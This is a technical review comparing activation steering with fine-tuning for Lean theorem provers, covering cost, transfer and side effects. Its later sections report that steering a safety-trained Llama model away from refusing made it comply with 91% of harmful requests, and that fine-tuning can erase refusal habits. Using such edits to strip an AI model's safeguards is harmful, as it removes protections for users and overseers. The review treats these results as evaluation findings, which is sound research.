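The subtraction is meant to cancel what both models learned from the GSM8K data and leave what reinforcement learning added. The result has as many numbers as the model has weights, so it is much more like fine-tuning than steering. Adding it to a model changes the output of each weight matrix by ΔW·x. This needs no training beyond that of the two donor models, but all three models must have the same architecture and vocabulary and should come from the same pretrained checkpoint.

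| Model and benchmark | Instruct model | With the weight vector | With the vector and "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| 1.5B, HumanEval (code) | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| 7B, HumanEval (code) | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| 1.5B, BigBenchHard (logic and other puzzles) | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% |
| 7B, BigBenchHard (logic and other puzzles) | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

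Zbeeb and colleagues emphasise the last column, but they don't report the instruct model's scores with the same step-by-step prompt, so part of that gain may come from the prompt. The vector alone adds 2.6 and 3.6 points on GSM8K. Each score comes from a single run, and the unmodified 1.5B model scores 45.1% on GSM8K in one experiment and 45.7% in another. The BigBenchHard score jumps, but it starts so low that a formatting problem is the most likely cause.

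The GSM8K scores are low too. In the bias-only study, reinforcement learning brought the base version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 78.9%, so the prompt or the scoring probably lowered the instruct models' scores. A vector that helped the model with that problem would raise its score even if its reasoning had not improved.

Subtracting the vector from the 1.5B instruct model lowered its GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%, a drop more than four times as large as the gain from adding the vector. Zbeeb and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. The evidence is weak without a random weight change of the same size as a control, because a random change might also lower the score, as random steering vectors did for theorem provers.

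### Does training bring out ability or create it?

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens skills the base model already has. To argue this, they explicitly assume that a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones. Something close to this is true by construction. Training the vectors leaves every matrix in the model unchanged, so any calculation the model does must still use the original matrices. When such a model scores as well as a fully trained one, the original weights were enough for that score.

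The results from the last layer are even harder to reconcile with the idea that training adds new ability. Without any training, adding the word "To" and using greedy decoding raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 14.3% to 35.5%, about 72% of the fully trained model's gain. Llama gains less from every method, and Qwen2.5 may be an unusually favourable case because it appears to have memorised some of the MATH500 problems.

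*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides the best-known evidence of that year. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using repeated sampling and pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved as many or more with many attempts. The study concludes that the base models could already produce all the trained models' solutions, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

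Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises the rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate with one attempt goes from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves the first but never solves the second.

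Results at large k are less reliable on tests that check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the base model's late successes could therefore be luck, and someone would have to read the working to find out. Checking proofs in Lean would avoid this problem, because a lucky guess at the answer doesn't produce a valid proof.

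*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to stay within the base model's limits, but argues that this is a fault of the usual procedure. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach. The paper proposes a curriculum to solve this. The explanation is convincing and matches how GRPO works. It also means that the 2025 results describe particular training runs and don't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

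Training on another model's reasoning traces can show the student solutions that it would never have found itself. Lean-STaR's results fit this account, because its lead over the model trained on plain pairs grew with the number of attempts. The lead should have shrunk if training had only made the model more consistent. The account also fits the results of Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids, which recovered very little of the gain from distillation.

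Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, searched a distilled model for the source of one new behavior, backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the hidden states of the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding this direction to the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model's did not have this effect.

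Ward and colleagues read this as evidence that training puts old representations to new use instead of building abilities from scratch. The base model already had the direction, but steering along it didn't cause backtracking because the model's later layers didn't respond to it that way. The weight change added that response in the distilled model. Ward and colleagues also suspect that several directions work together to produce backtracking, so a different edit might still make the base model do it.

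On this evidence, short runs of reinforcement learning on small models mostly bring out abilities the models already have, and a trained vector can do nearly as much. Distillation seems to add more. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer, so the results may not hold for far stronger provers such as Leanstral 1.5.

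## What each method costs

Computing a steering vector takes little time, but steering also requires supplying the data, choosing the settings and running the model on every new theorem. In total, steering takes far less time and compute than expert iteration, but not much less than a small LoRA run.

### Computing the vector

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Kirtania and Iyer report that building a vector took about one hour on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. They call this 60 times cheaper than LoRA. But in the June version, they report that training the rank-8 LoRA also took about one hour, which would make the two about equal.

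The LoRA run in the June version took about three times as many operations as computing the vector. To compute the vector, the model makes one forward pass over each of the two prompts in a pair. Training on a prompt takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which works out how the weights should change. With LoRA, the backward pass takes about as many operations as the forward pass, because most of the weights are frozen. One epoch of LoRA on the reasoning prompts therefore takes about as many operations as computing the vector from all the pairs. The run had three epochs, and it would have needed about 60 to take 60 times as many operations.

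Confusing minutes with hours would also produce a ratio of 60, but one minute is too short to compute this vector. About 7,400 of the 10,000 pairs passed the filter, leaving 14,800 prompts. Even at its theoretical peak speed, an A100 could process only about 90 tokens per prompt in a minute. The reported hour is plausible, especially if it includes the filtering step, in which the model answered all 20,000 original prompts.

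### Who paid for the thoughts

Kirtania and Iyer didn't have to pay for the thoughts in their prompts, because Lin and colleagues had already paid for them. The steering paper links to a dataset called Lean-STaR-plus, so the thoughts probably came from the 140,000 that GPT-4o wrote for the stronger base model. Lin and colleagues list the expense of using GPT-4 as a limitation of their method.

Steering a prover for another proof assistant might require buying new thoughts, but fewer than fine-tuning would. The steering sample was about a fifth the size of the set that GPT-4 wrote for the main Lean-STaR experiment, and the average used for steering may need even fewer examples. Vitenko's vector for shorter reasoning came from 35 pairs of hidden states. Prompts that only ask for a thought would avoid this expense, if they work as well for proofs as they did in Ye and colleagues' tests on chat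 models.

### What fine-tuning costs

The supervised stages of Lean-STaR probably took little compute. If the examples average 500 tokens and the GPUs run at 40% of their peak speed, one pass over the 231,240 plain pairs takes about 11 A100-hours, and one pass over the thoughts GPT-4 generated takes another 2.5 hours. The resulting model scored 32.8%, practically level with steering.

Expert iteration takes much more compute, because the model has to attempt a whole library of theorems. Lin and colleagues needed about four days on eight A100s, or 768 GPU-hours, to collect the data for the first round, and the resulting model proved three more miniF2F theorems. The two rounds together gained five theorems and used about 1,500 GPU-hours, if the second took as long as the first. Training on the GPT-4 thoughts gained eight theorems and took a few GPU-hours, plus an unknown charge from OpenAI.

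InternLM2.5-StepProver took far more compute. Wu and colleagues used 21,364 CPU-days on its expert iteration and roughly one GPU-day for every 11 CPU-days, which comes to about 1,900 GPU-days, or 47,000 GPU-hours.

| Problems in Lean-Workbook-Plus | Number | CPU-days | Average per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved or disproved | 14,075 | 331 (1.5%) | 34 minutes |
| Never settled | 68,200 | 21,033 (98.5%) | 7.4 hours |

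Almost all the computation went to problems that the prover never settled. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because nobody knows beforehand which problems the prover will fail to settle. To reduce the waste, Wu and colleagues had their critic select the more promising half of the problems for the final stage.

For newer provers, much of the compute goes into making the data. Leang and colleagues generated about 2.5 million examples for Pythagoras-Prover in 2026, and about 840,000 passed the check in Lean. The proofs for the easy and medium problems came from Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained. Two epochs of LoRA on the 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras model would take roughly 1,200 hours on H100s, the successor to the A100, if every accepted example filled the 8,192-token limit and the GPUs ran at 40% of peak speed. This estimate leaves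 out reinforcement learning and the later training on 2 million examples. Leang and colleagues didn't check all of those later examples because running Lean on so many would have taken too much compute.

Users don't have to repeat any of this computation if the developers release the weights. Kirtania and Iyer could steer StepProver because Wu and colleagues had already run the 21,364 CPU-days of computation and published the model. Most users therefore only have to choose between steering a published prover and training it a little further.

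### Tuning can cost more than the vector

An experimenter still has to find a layer and a strength that work. Suppose the search covers 12 layers and five strengths, or 60 combinations, on the 244 validation problems of miniF2F. At half a GPU-minute per problem, it takes

60 × 244 × 0.5 minutes = 7,320 minutes = 122 GPU-hours

This is over a hundred times the cost of computing the vector.

The half-minute figure comes from Lin and colleagues' expert iteration, where each theorem got 32 attempts of at most five tactics and a time limit of one minute. Their final tests allowed 50 tactics per attempt, so a search at that budget could take up to ten times as long. StepProver's budget of 2×32×600 allows up to 240 times as many tactics per theorem as expert iteration did. Most research groups could not run a full search over layers and strengths at such budgets.

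The search can use less compute. Comparing the saved activations can narrow the choice to a few layers, as Kirtania and Iyer did, and a short run on a few dozen theorems is enough to reject steering strengths that break the model's syntax. Searching two layers and five strengths takes about 20 GPU-hours instead of 122.

Fine-tuning has to pay for the same validation runs, and each new setting also needs a new training run. The following comparison uses ten settings for each method and one hour for each LoRA run:

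| A100-hours | Steering | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the vector or training | 1 | 10 |
| Testing ten settings on 244 theorems | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 21 | 30 |

Steering costs a tenth as much as fine-tuning in the first row but only 30% less overall, because testing accounts for most of the cost of both methods. The gap would be wider for a method with long training runs, and narrower if the LoRA settings included several checkpoints from the same run.

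### Running the steered model

Adding a vector at one layer takes a few thousand additions per token, while a 7-billion-parameter model does about 14 billion operations for the same token. LoRA doesn't have to slow the model down either, because its update can be merged into the weights.

The written thoughts take more compute. If a model writes a 40-token thought before a five-token tactic, it generates nine times as much text. Total compute rises by a smaller factor, because the model also has to read the proof state and Lean has to run the tactic. Models fine-tuned to write thoughts need the same extra compute, so it doesn't favour either method.

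Current reasoning provers generate far more tokens. Pythagoras-Prover generates about 18,700 per attempt on PutnamBench, or roughly 600,000 for 32 attempts at one theorem. With outputs that long, a vector that safely shortened the reasoning could save more tokens than one that encouraged reasoning.

Steering also needs software that can change hidden states. Many groups run models on vLLM, an open-source program that gets much of its speed from a fixed, heavily optimised sequence of operations. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM doesn't let users read or change hidden states on its own, and they provide a plug-in that does. Users set the vector, layers and strength in a configuration file and can change them for each request, so one copy of the model can serve both steered and unsteered attempts. They describe the slowdown as small, but warn that editing too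 many states can make the software much slower.

A merged LoRA needs no such plug-in, because the result is an ordinary model with different weights. A constant steering vector stored as a bias could also run without one, if the software supports a bias at that point in the network.

Steering a model normally requires its weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude Fable 5, on which EasyProver is built. Some companies have offered fine-tuning without releasing the weights. Extra attempts and changes to the prompt need only ordinary access.

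### Spending the compute on more attempts

The simplest alternative to either method is to let the unchanged prover try more often. Wu and colleagues' scores for StepProver on miniF2F-test show how much this can achieve:

| Attempts (each ×32×600) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 47.3% | 52.6% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 59.4% |
| Half best-first, half critic-guided | – | 58.5% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 65.9% |

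Going from one attempt to four adds 5.3 points with best-first search, more than the 3.7 points InternLM2 gained from steering. Going from 64 to 256 adds only 0.2 points. More attempts are therefore a good use of compute only at first, unless something such as the critic makes them more varied.

Lean-STaR allows a more direct comparison between training and extra attempts. On the stronger InternLM2-Plus-7B, the model trained on plain pairs scored 43.4% with 64 attempts, the same as the model trained on thoughts scored with 32. Doubling the attempts therefore helped as much as training on 140,000 thoughts, and it may not have used more compute at run time, because attempts without thoughts are shorter. The result was the opposite on the weaker InternLM2-7B, where the plain-pair model scored only 30.3% with 64 attempts, below both the steered model (32.4%) and the model trained on thoughts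 (32.8%) with 32 attempts.

The better choice also depends on how many theorems the user wants to prove. Tuning is done once, while extra attempts use more compute with every theorem. Making 32 more attempts at a theorem takes half a GPU-minute, so the 123 GPU-hours used for a vector and a 60-setting search would be enough to do this for about 14,800 theorems. With a few hundred theorems, it makes sense to try extra attempts first, but a vector that reliably helps would be a better use of compute for a library of 100,000.

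On harder problems, extra attempts keep helping at higher counts. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solves 48 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. On the easier miniF2F, it proves 89.8% of problems with 32 attempts, and increasing the number to 2,048 adds only about three percentage points.

The number of attempts can be a poor measure of compute, though. Goedel-Prover-V2 can use Lean's error messages to correct a failed proof, and each correction makes the model reread a long history. Leang and colleagues estimate the work done by attention as

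ma + a(a + 1)/2

where m is the number of tokens in the prompt and a is the number the model writes. The second term arises because each new token also attends to everything written before it. By this measure, one Goedel attempt with two rounds of correction costs about as much as six fresh attempts by Pythagoras-Prover. At nearly equal cost, 1,024 fresh attempts solved 88 PutnamBench problems and 184 self-correcting ones solved 86. The formula ignores model size and the rest of the network's work. Counting only the tokens written, a self-correcting attempt costs about 3.4 times as much as a fresh one.

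### Tactic hints in the prompt

Making each attempt start differently takes even less compute. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested this on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes whole proofs. Burton compared 16 attempts from the same prompt with a fixed schedule of 16 prompts, in which one was unchanged, 14 began the proof with a different tactic such as `intro` or `norm_num`, and one included a hint in words. Writing the schedule takes no GPU time, and it is the same for every theorem.

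| Attempts | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 38 (15.6%) | 42 (17.2%) | 42 (17.2%) |
| Tactic hints | 55 (22.5%) | 58 (23.8%) | 60 (24.6%) |

Each entry is the number of theorems proved out of 244. In two further runs with 16 attempts, the hints added 9 and 11 theorems, making the average gain 12.3 over the three runs. With the ordinary prompt, all 64 attempts began with the same tactic for about half the theorems. The hints directly corrected this repetition.

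Burton also checked whether just any change to the prompt would help. Rewording the instruction left the total at 38, and adding meaningless comments lowered it to 25. Giving hints only in words raised it to 48, so the content of the hints mattered.

But the baseline is suspiciously weak. Wu and colleagues list 50.0% for the same model with 32 attempts, almost three times Burton's 17.2%. Burton's version of the base model proved no theorems, while *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports 39.2% for the base model with 3,200 attempts and three worked examples in the prompt. Differences in the number of attempts and the prompts explain some of the second gap, but something in Burton's setup probably lowered both models' scores. The hints may have partly corrected that problem. Most of the theorems gained were ones that other provers usually solve, which fits this explanation.

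The hints didn't help every prover. With them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 127 theorems instead of 126, and Goedel-Prover-SFT, an earlier Goedel model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, proved ten fewer on average. Burton suggests that reinforcement learning makes a prover abandon useful opening tactics, which the hints then restore. Burton also accepts a simpler explanation, that hints help mainly when a model starts from a low score.

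Testing a schedule of hints on the 244 validation problems takes about two GPU-hours at Lin and colleagues' rate, which is little enough to do before building a vector. If the steered model can't beat the unsteered one with hints, steering isn't worth tuning. The two methods could also be combined, with the hints varying the first tactic and the vector encouraging written reasoning afterwards.

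## What carries over to other problems, and what is lost

A steering vector or a training run is more useful if it also helps outside the benchmark used to evaluate it. The gain might carry over to harder problems, another proof language, another model or tasks outside mathematics. On tasks outside mathematics, the main concern is that both methods can make a model worse at things it used to do well.

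### Harder and less familiar theorems

Kirtania and Iyer also tested steering on PutnamBench, where StepProver proved 7 of the 657 Lean problems with the vector and 6 without it. InternLM2-7B proved 4 either way.

A one-problem lead is no evidence that steering helps. If the vector did nothing, one of the two runs would still usually come out ahead by chance, and half the time it would be the steered one. The two StepProver scores may also come from different searches, since the results list best-first search for the unsteered prover and parallel sampling for the steered one. Kirtania and Iyer probably copied StepProver's score of 6 problems from Wu and colleagues, who reported it at the same nominal budget, on a 640-problem version of the benchmark and with a critic guiding one of the two attempts.

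Fine-tuning on the scale of StepProver did no better than steering on PutnamBench. StepProver's predecessor, InternLM2-StepProver, solved 5 of the 640 problems in one attempt, and StepProver, after long expert iteration, solved 6 in two attempts. Wu and colleagues present this as progress on an unfamiliar kind of problem, but the lead is again one problem. Later fine-tuned provers with much more training have solved hundreds of PutnamBench problems, which nobody has shown steering can do.

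There is better evidence for fine-tuning in the 320 Mathlib theorems that Lin and colleagues kept out of training. These come from a part of the LeanDojo benchmark where every proof needs at least one lemma that no training proof used. The gains at each stage can be set beside those on miniF2F:

| Latest stage of training | LeanDojo | Gain | miniF2F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | – | 28.7% | – |
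| Plain pairs of state and tactic | 30.6% | 0.9 | 29.5% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4's thoughts | 35.6% | 5.0 | 32.8% | 3.3 |
| Expert iteration, first round | 38.4% | 2.8 | 34.0% | 1.2 |
| Expert iteration, second round | 39.4% | 1.0 | 34.8% | 0.8 |

The full recipe gained 9.7 points on LeanDojo and 6.1 on miniF2F. The extra gain on LeanDojo came from the thoughts and from expert iteration, as the plain pairs added about as little there as on miniF2F. The training data and LeanDojo both come from Mathlib, but familiarity with the library is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because it should also have made the plain pairs much more helpful on LeanDojo. A thought written for a Mathlib step may suit other Mathlib steps better than it suits a competition inequality.

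The 3.6-point difference between the two gains is also uncertain. If training made the model fail on 10 LeanDojo theorems and 8 miniF2F theorems that it could prove before, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. The results do support the conclusion that fine-tuning on Mathlib also helped on competition problems, so a good part of what the model learned wasn't specific to the library.

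StepProver learned mostly from competition-style problems, so ProofNet, a set of theorems from undergraduate textbooks, tests whether that learning transfers to a different kind of problem. Wu and colleagues kept ProofNet out of expert iteration.

| Prover | Budget | Pass rate on ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-StepProver | 1×32×100 | 18.1% |
| InternLM2-StepProver | 4×32×600 | 18.8% |
| StepProver with critic | 64×32×600 | 23.6% |
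| StepProver with critic | 256×32×600 | 27.0% |

The newer prover had at least 16 times as many attempts as the older one, plus a critic, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training. But more search alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because the older prover gained only 0.7 points when its budget grew 24-fold. Some of what StepProver learned from competition problems therefore seems to have carried over to textbook mathematics. Testing both provers at 4×32×600 without the critic would show how much.

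### From Lean to Rocq

Kirtania and Iyer also applied the Lean-derived steering vector to StepProver as it wrote proofs in Rocq. StepProver proved 1 of 412 PutnamBench problems with steering and none without it.

The proved problem, from the 1988 competition, asks for a proof that every composite number n can be written as xy + yz + zx + 1 with x, y and z positive integers. Since n is composite, n = ab with a and b both greater than 1. The steered proof takes x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, which gives

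xy + y + x + 1 = (x + 1)(y + 1) = ab

For n = 15 = 3 × 5, this gives x = 2, y = 4 and z = 1, and 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. The problem requires one good choice, after which the algebra is routine.

A single proof is very weak evidence of the prover's ability. If the unsteered prover solved one Rocq problem per run on average, it would still solve none in about 37% of runs. Even with an average of three, it would solve none in about 5% of runs.

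The steered model proved the problem in Rocq but not in Lean, the language the vector came from. Kirtania and Iyer take the Rocq proof as a sign that the vector captures reasoning strategies that work across proof assistants, but the Lean failure is a reason to doubt this. They suggest that differences in tactic libraries or in the model's familiarity with each syntax might explain the failure. The same differences could also explain the success in Rocq without any help from the vector.

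The habit of writing comments visibly carried over. The Rocq proof has a comment in ordinary English before almost every step, as the steered Lean proofs do. This is unsurprising, because English comments look nearly the same in Rocq and Lean. Showing that reasoning carried over too would require repeated runs on problems stated in both languages, and a control in which the prompt asks the model to write comments.

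### From one model to another

The numbers in a steering vector are meaningful only in the model they came from. Two models trained separately may both have a direction for written reasoning, but there is no reason for its coordinates to be the same in both. Transfer is more promising between models derived from the same earlier model, because further training may leave most of the coordinates roughly unchanged.

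Sinii and colleagues tested this with vectors trained by reinforcement learning, one per layer. They moved the vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 at two sizes, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model tested | No vectors | Another model's vectors | Its own vectors |
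|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 13.4% | 23.2% (from base) | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3% | 19.5% (from base) | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0% | 30.0% (from Math) | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 35.8% | 37.5% (from base) | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 35.8% | 34.8% (from Math) | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, base model's prompt format | 3.3% | 17.0% (from base) | 21.8% |
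| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, usual prompt format | 11.8% | 11.7% (from base) | 26.1% |

Sinii and colleagues tried 14 transfers, not counting the last row. Borrowed vectors raised the score in 13 of them, and on average they gave 37% of the gain from the model's own vectors. The share ranged from −34% to 94%. The lowest figure represents a loss of just one point for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, because its own vectors gained it only three points.

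In the two Llama rows, the borrowed vectors may mostly have made up for a poorly suited prompt format. They added almost 14 points when the instruction-tuned model was given the base model's format, but nothing when it was given its usual one. The instruction-tuned model scores only 3.3% with the base model's format, which the vectors were trained to work with. This matches the earlier finding that a good part of a trained vector's benefit comes from small matters of presentation, such as starting the answer with the right word.

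Nobody seems to have used one model's theorem-proving vector in another model, and Kirtania and Iyer built a new one for each prover. Computing a difference-of-means vector takes only forward passes, so reusing one would save little compute. Reuse would matter more for trained vectors, which need a reinforcement learning run.

### What steering can damage

Kirtania and Iyer write that steering improves proofs without affecting unrelated aspects of the model's performance, but they report tests only of theorem proving. The best measurements of side effects come from vectors made for other purposes. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards truthful answers, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction by humans). For each behaviour, they chose the steering strength that produced the most of it, then tested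 the steered model on GSM8K, science questions (ARC), everyday common sense (HellaSwag) and following instructions (IFBench).

| Version of the model | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% | 26.2% |
| Vector in the residual stream | 14.0% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 14.5% |
| Vector in the attention queries | 22.5% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 11.5% |
| Vector in the queries, corrected (SKOP) | 66.6% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 25.0% |
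| LoRA | 29.0% | 38.5% | 52.6% | 16.8% |

Steering with an ordinary residual-stream vector leaves the model able to solve fewer than one in five of the GSM8K problems it could solve before, and its ARC and HellaSwag scores drop to about the level of random guessing among four choices.

The losses that Luo and colleagues report are close to a worst case, because they steered at every layer and picked strengths without regard to the damage. Kirtania and Iyer steered much more gently, at one or two layers with α = 0.8. The purpose of the vector matters too. Kayan and Zhang's difference-of-means vector for step-by-step reasoning raised the GSM8K score of a similar Llama model, although it did some harm outside mathematics. A loss of common sense may not bother the users of a prover, which needs to be good at only one task, but it would bother the users of a general assistant.

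Luo and colleagues traced much of the damage from query steering to attention. When a model writes a token, each attention head compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k from every token so far. The score for token j is q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of these vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength, changes the gap between the scores of two tokens a and b by

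λ r·(kₐ − k_b) / √d

Steering leaves a head's attention weights unchanged if it raises every token's score by the same amount, but if it lowers an important token's score relative to the rest, that token gets less weight.

A small change in attention scores can matter a lot. Suppose a word problem gives a price, and the price's token has a score of 4 while 50 other tokens each have a score of 0. The price then gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 50), or 52%, of the attention. If steering narrows the gap by 1, that share falls to 29%.

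Attention is similarly concentrated in real models. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues measured each head at each step, and with the power-seeking vector at a strength of 4, the share going to these tokens fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases.

One GSM8K question states that a pizza delivery costs $15, but the steered model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. When Luo and colleagues tested 100 questions at a higher steering strength, accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, and the share of answers that wrongly called information missing rose from zero to 11%. These false claims could therefore account for up to half of the drop in accuracy.

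The correction, SKOP, uses a sample of ordinary tasks to find the directions in which changing the query moves attention away from the important tokens. It then removes those directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. This brought accuracy on the 100 questions back to 70% and kept almost all of the power-seeking behaviour. Merely shrinking the vector in the same heads works much less well. In a test with the truthfulness vector, shrinking it to the same length as the corrected one left an average of 36.4% on GSM8K and HellaSwag, compared with 62.6% for SKOP, although both versions were about equally effective at producing truthful answers.

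Long contexts make the problem worse, even for a harmless vector. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks and asked it to retrieve a value hidden in a long text. With either of two attention-based steering methods, the model found the value at least 98% of the time at 1,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 72.6% and 55.7%, compared with 97.8% without steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

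This is a concern for provers because a tactic often depends on one hypothesis in a long proof state, and current reasoning provers write thousands of tokens per attempt. A reasoning vector may not have the same effect, however. Sinii and colleagues found that a trained vector near the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked mostly without changing attention patterns. SKOP can't be applied directly to the theorem-proving vectors, because an edit to the residual stream changes the keys, the values and the MLP's input as well as the queries. The simplest check would be to count how often Lean rejects a steered tactic because it names a hypothesis that doesn't exist.

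### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can do comparable harm, as the LoRA row in the table shows. When Luo and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA to produce the same behaviours, the GSM8K score fell from 75.2% to 29.0%. In a separate test on truthfulness, the model did worse on the ordinary tests as they trained the LoRA on more examples, while the scores with SKOP stayed fairly stable.

They included LoRA as a point of reference and tried only one standard configuration, so a lower learning rate or some ordinary examples mixed into the training data might have avoided much of the forgetting. The training examples also had nothing to do with mathematics, so the result doesn't show how much a model forgets when it learns to write proofs. Lin and colleagues and Wu and colleagues didn't measure this either, because they tested their provers only on formal mathematics.

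Any fine-tuning can cause forgetting because every task uses the same weights. A loss computed on proof states and tactics measures only how well the model predicts tactics, so the model can get worse at summarising a letter without the loss increasing. It can also lose the habit of refusing if the data contains no requests that it should refuse. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on proofs should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even though the data is harmless.

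Reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting than supervised training on text the model did not write. Supervised training raises the probability of whatever the examples contain, including words the model would almost never have written. If the model gives a recorded tactic a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and training raises that probability sharply. In reinforcement learning, the model would write that tactic in only about one attempt in a hundred, so most updates change how often it writes things it already tends to write. The model should therefore stay closer to the original and forget less.

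Expert iteration should share some of this advantage because, although it trains by imitation, it imitates the model's own successful proofs. By this reasoning, the stage of Lean-STaR that uses GPT-4's thoughts is the riskiest, and it is also the stage that helped most. The experiments with trained vectors are consistent with this. If one vector per layer can recover nearly all the gain from reinforcement learning, the useful change is small. However, none of this evidence measures forgetting. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same theorems in both ways until the pass rates match, then compare the two resulting models on tasks outside mathematics.

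### Switching a change off

Damage matters less if users can undo it. They can weaken steering, turn it off, or apply it only to requests for proofs.

Full fine-tuning overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires a stored copy of the originals, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. LoRA is much closer to steering, because an unmerged adapter is a separate file that users can detach or load only for some requests. They can also weaken its effect by multiplying the added matrix BA by a number between 0 and 1. Kirtania and Iyer's rank-8 adapter has 1,338,656 parameters and takes about 2.7 megabytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for a steering vector of 4,096 numbers. Both are tiny next to the model, so easy reversal favors steering over full fine-tuning but hardly over LoRA.

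Steering continues to affect an answer after it is turned off halfway through. The text written so far stays in the context and influences what follows. Software also normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time, and those in the layers after the edit come from steered hidden states. To get the original model's continuation of the same text, the software has to discard the stored keys and values and process the text again without steering.

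### Testing a steered model

Tests of the original model may not apply after steering, even though steering leaves the weights unchanged. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce in the unsteered model.

A model accepts only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and context length are limited. Each prompt produces particular hidden states, so the states that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Pushing a hidden state from one of these points in some direction will almost never land it exactly on another.

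The proof must account for the steering vector being computed from the same model rather than chosen at random. Mishra and colleagues take the squared distance between a steered state from one prompt and a natural state from another, and treat it as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth activation functions, this distance is an analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero. A difference-of-means vector is also an analytic function of the weights, so the argument covers it too. An experimenter could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the states would then almost surely differ at the next.

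A search for matching prompts in three chat models with up to about one billion parameters tried every token at each position. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered states but failed at the first token with steered states. The natural states nearest to the steered ones usually came from the original prompt, which produced the model's ordinary behaviour. Putting up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in the prompt eventually made the model behave similarly, but moved its hidden states further from the steered ones.

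The theorem covers only exact matches, so it is weaker than it may sound. Adding a billionth to one coordinate of a hidden state would also move it off the set of reachable points, but would almost certainly not change the model's answer. The distance from the steered state to the nearest natural one is what matters in practice, and Mishra and colleagues leave that for future work. Their experiment with examples suggests that a prompt can also produce the same answer through different hidden states.

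Mishra and colleagues still give sound practical advice when they ask developers to report tests with prompts and tests with steering separately, since neither can replace the other. In one of their results, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training complied with none of 572 harmful requests without steering, but with 91% of them when steered away from refusing. This shows that good results from prompt tests can fail to hold once someone edits the hidden states. It doesn't imply that a reasoning vector would have the same effect, because this vector was meant to suppress refusals. Bad behaviour under steering also doesn't prove that a user could cause it with a prompt.

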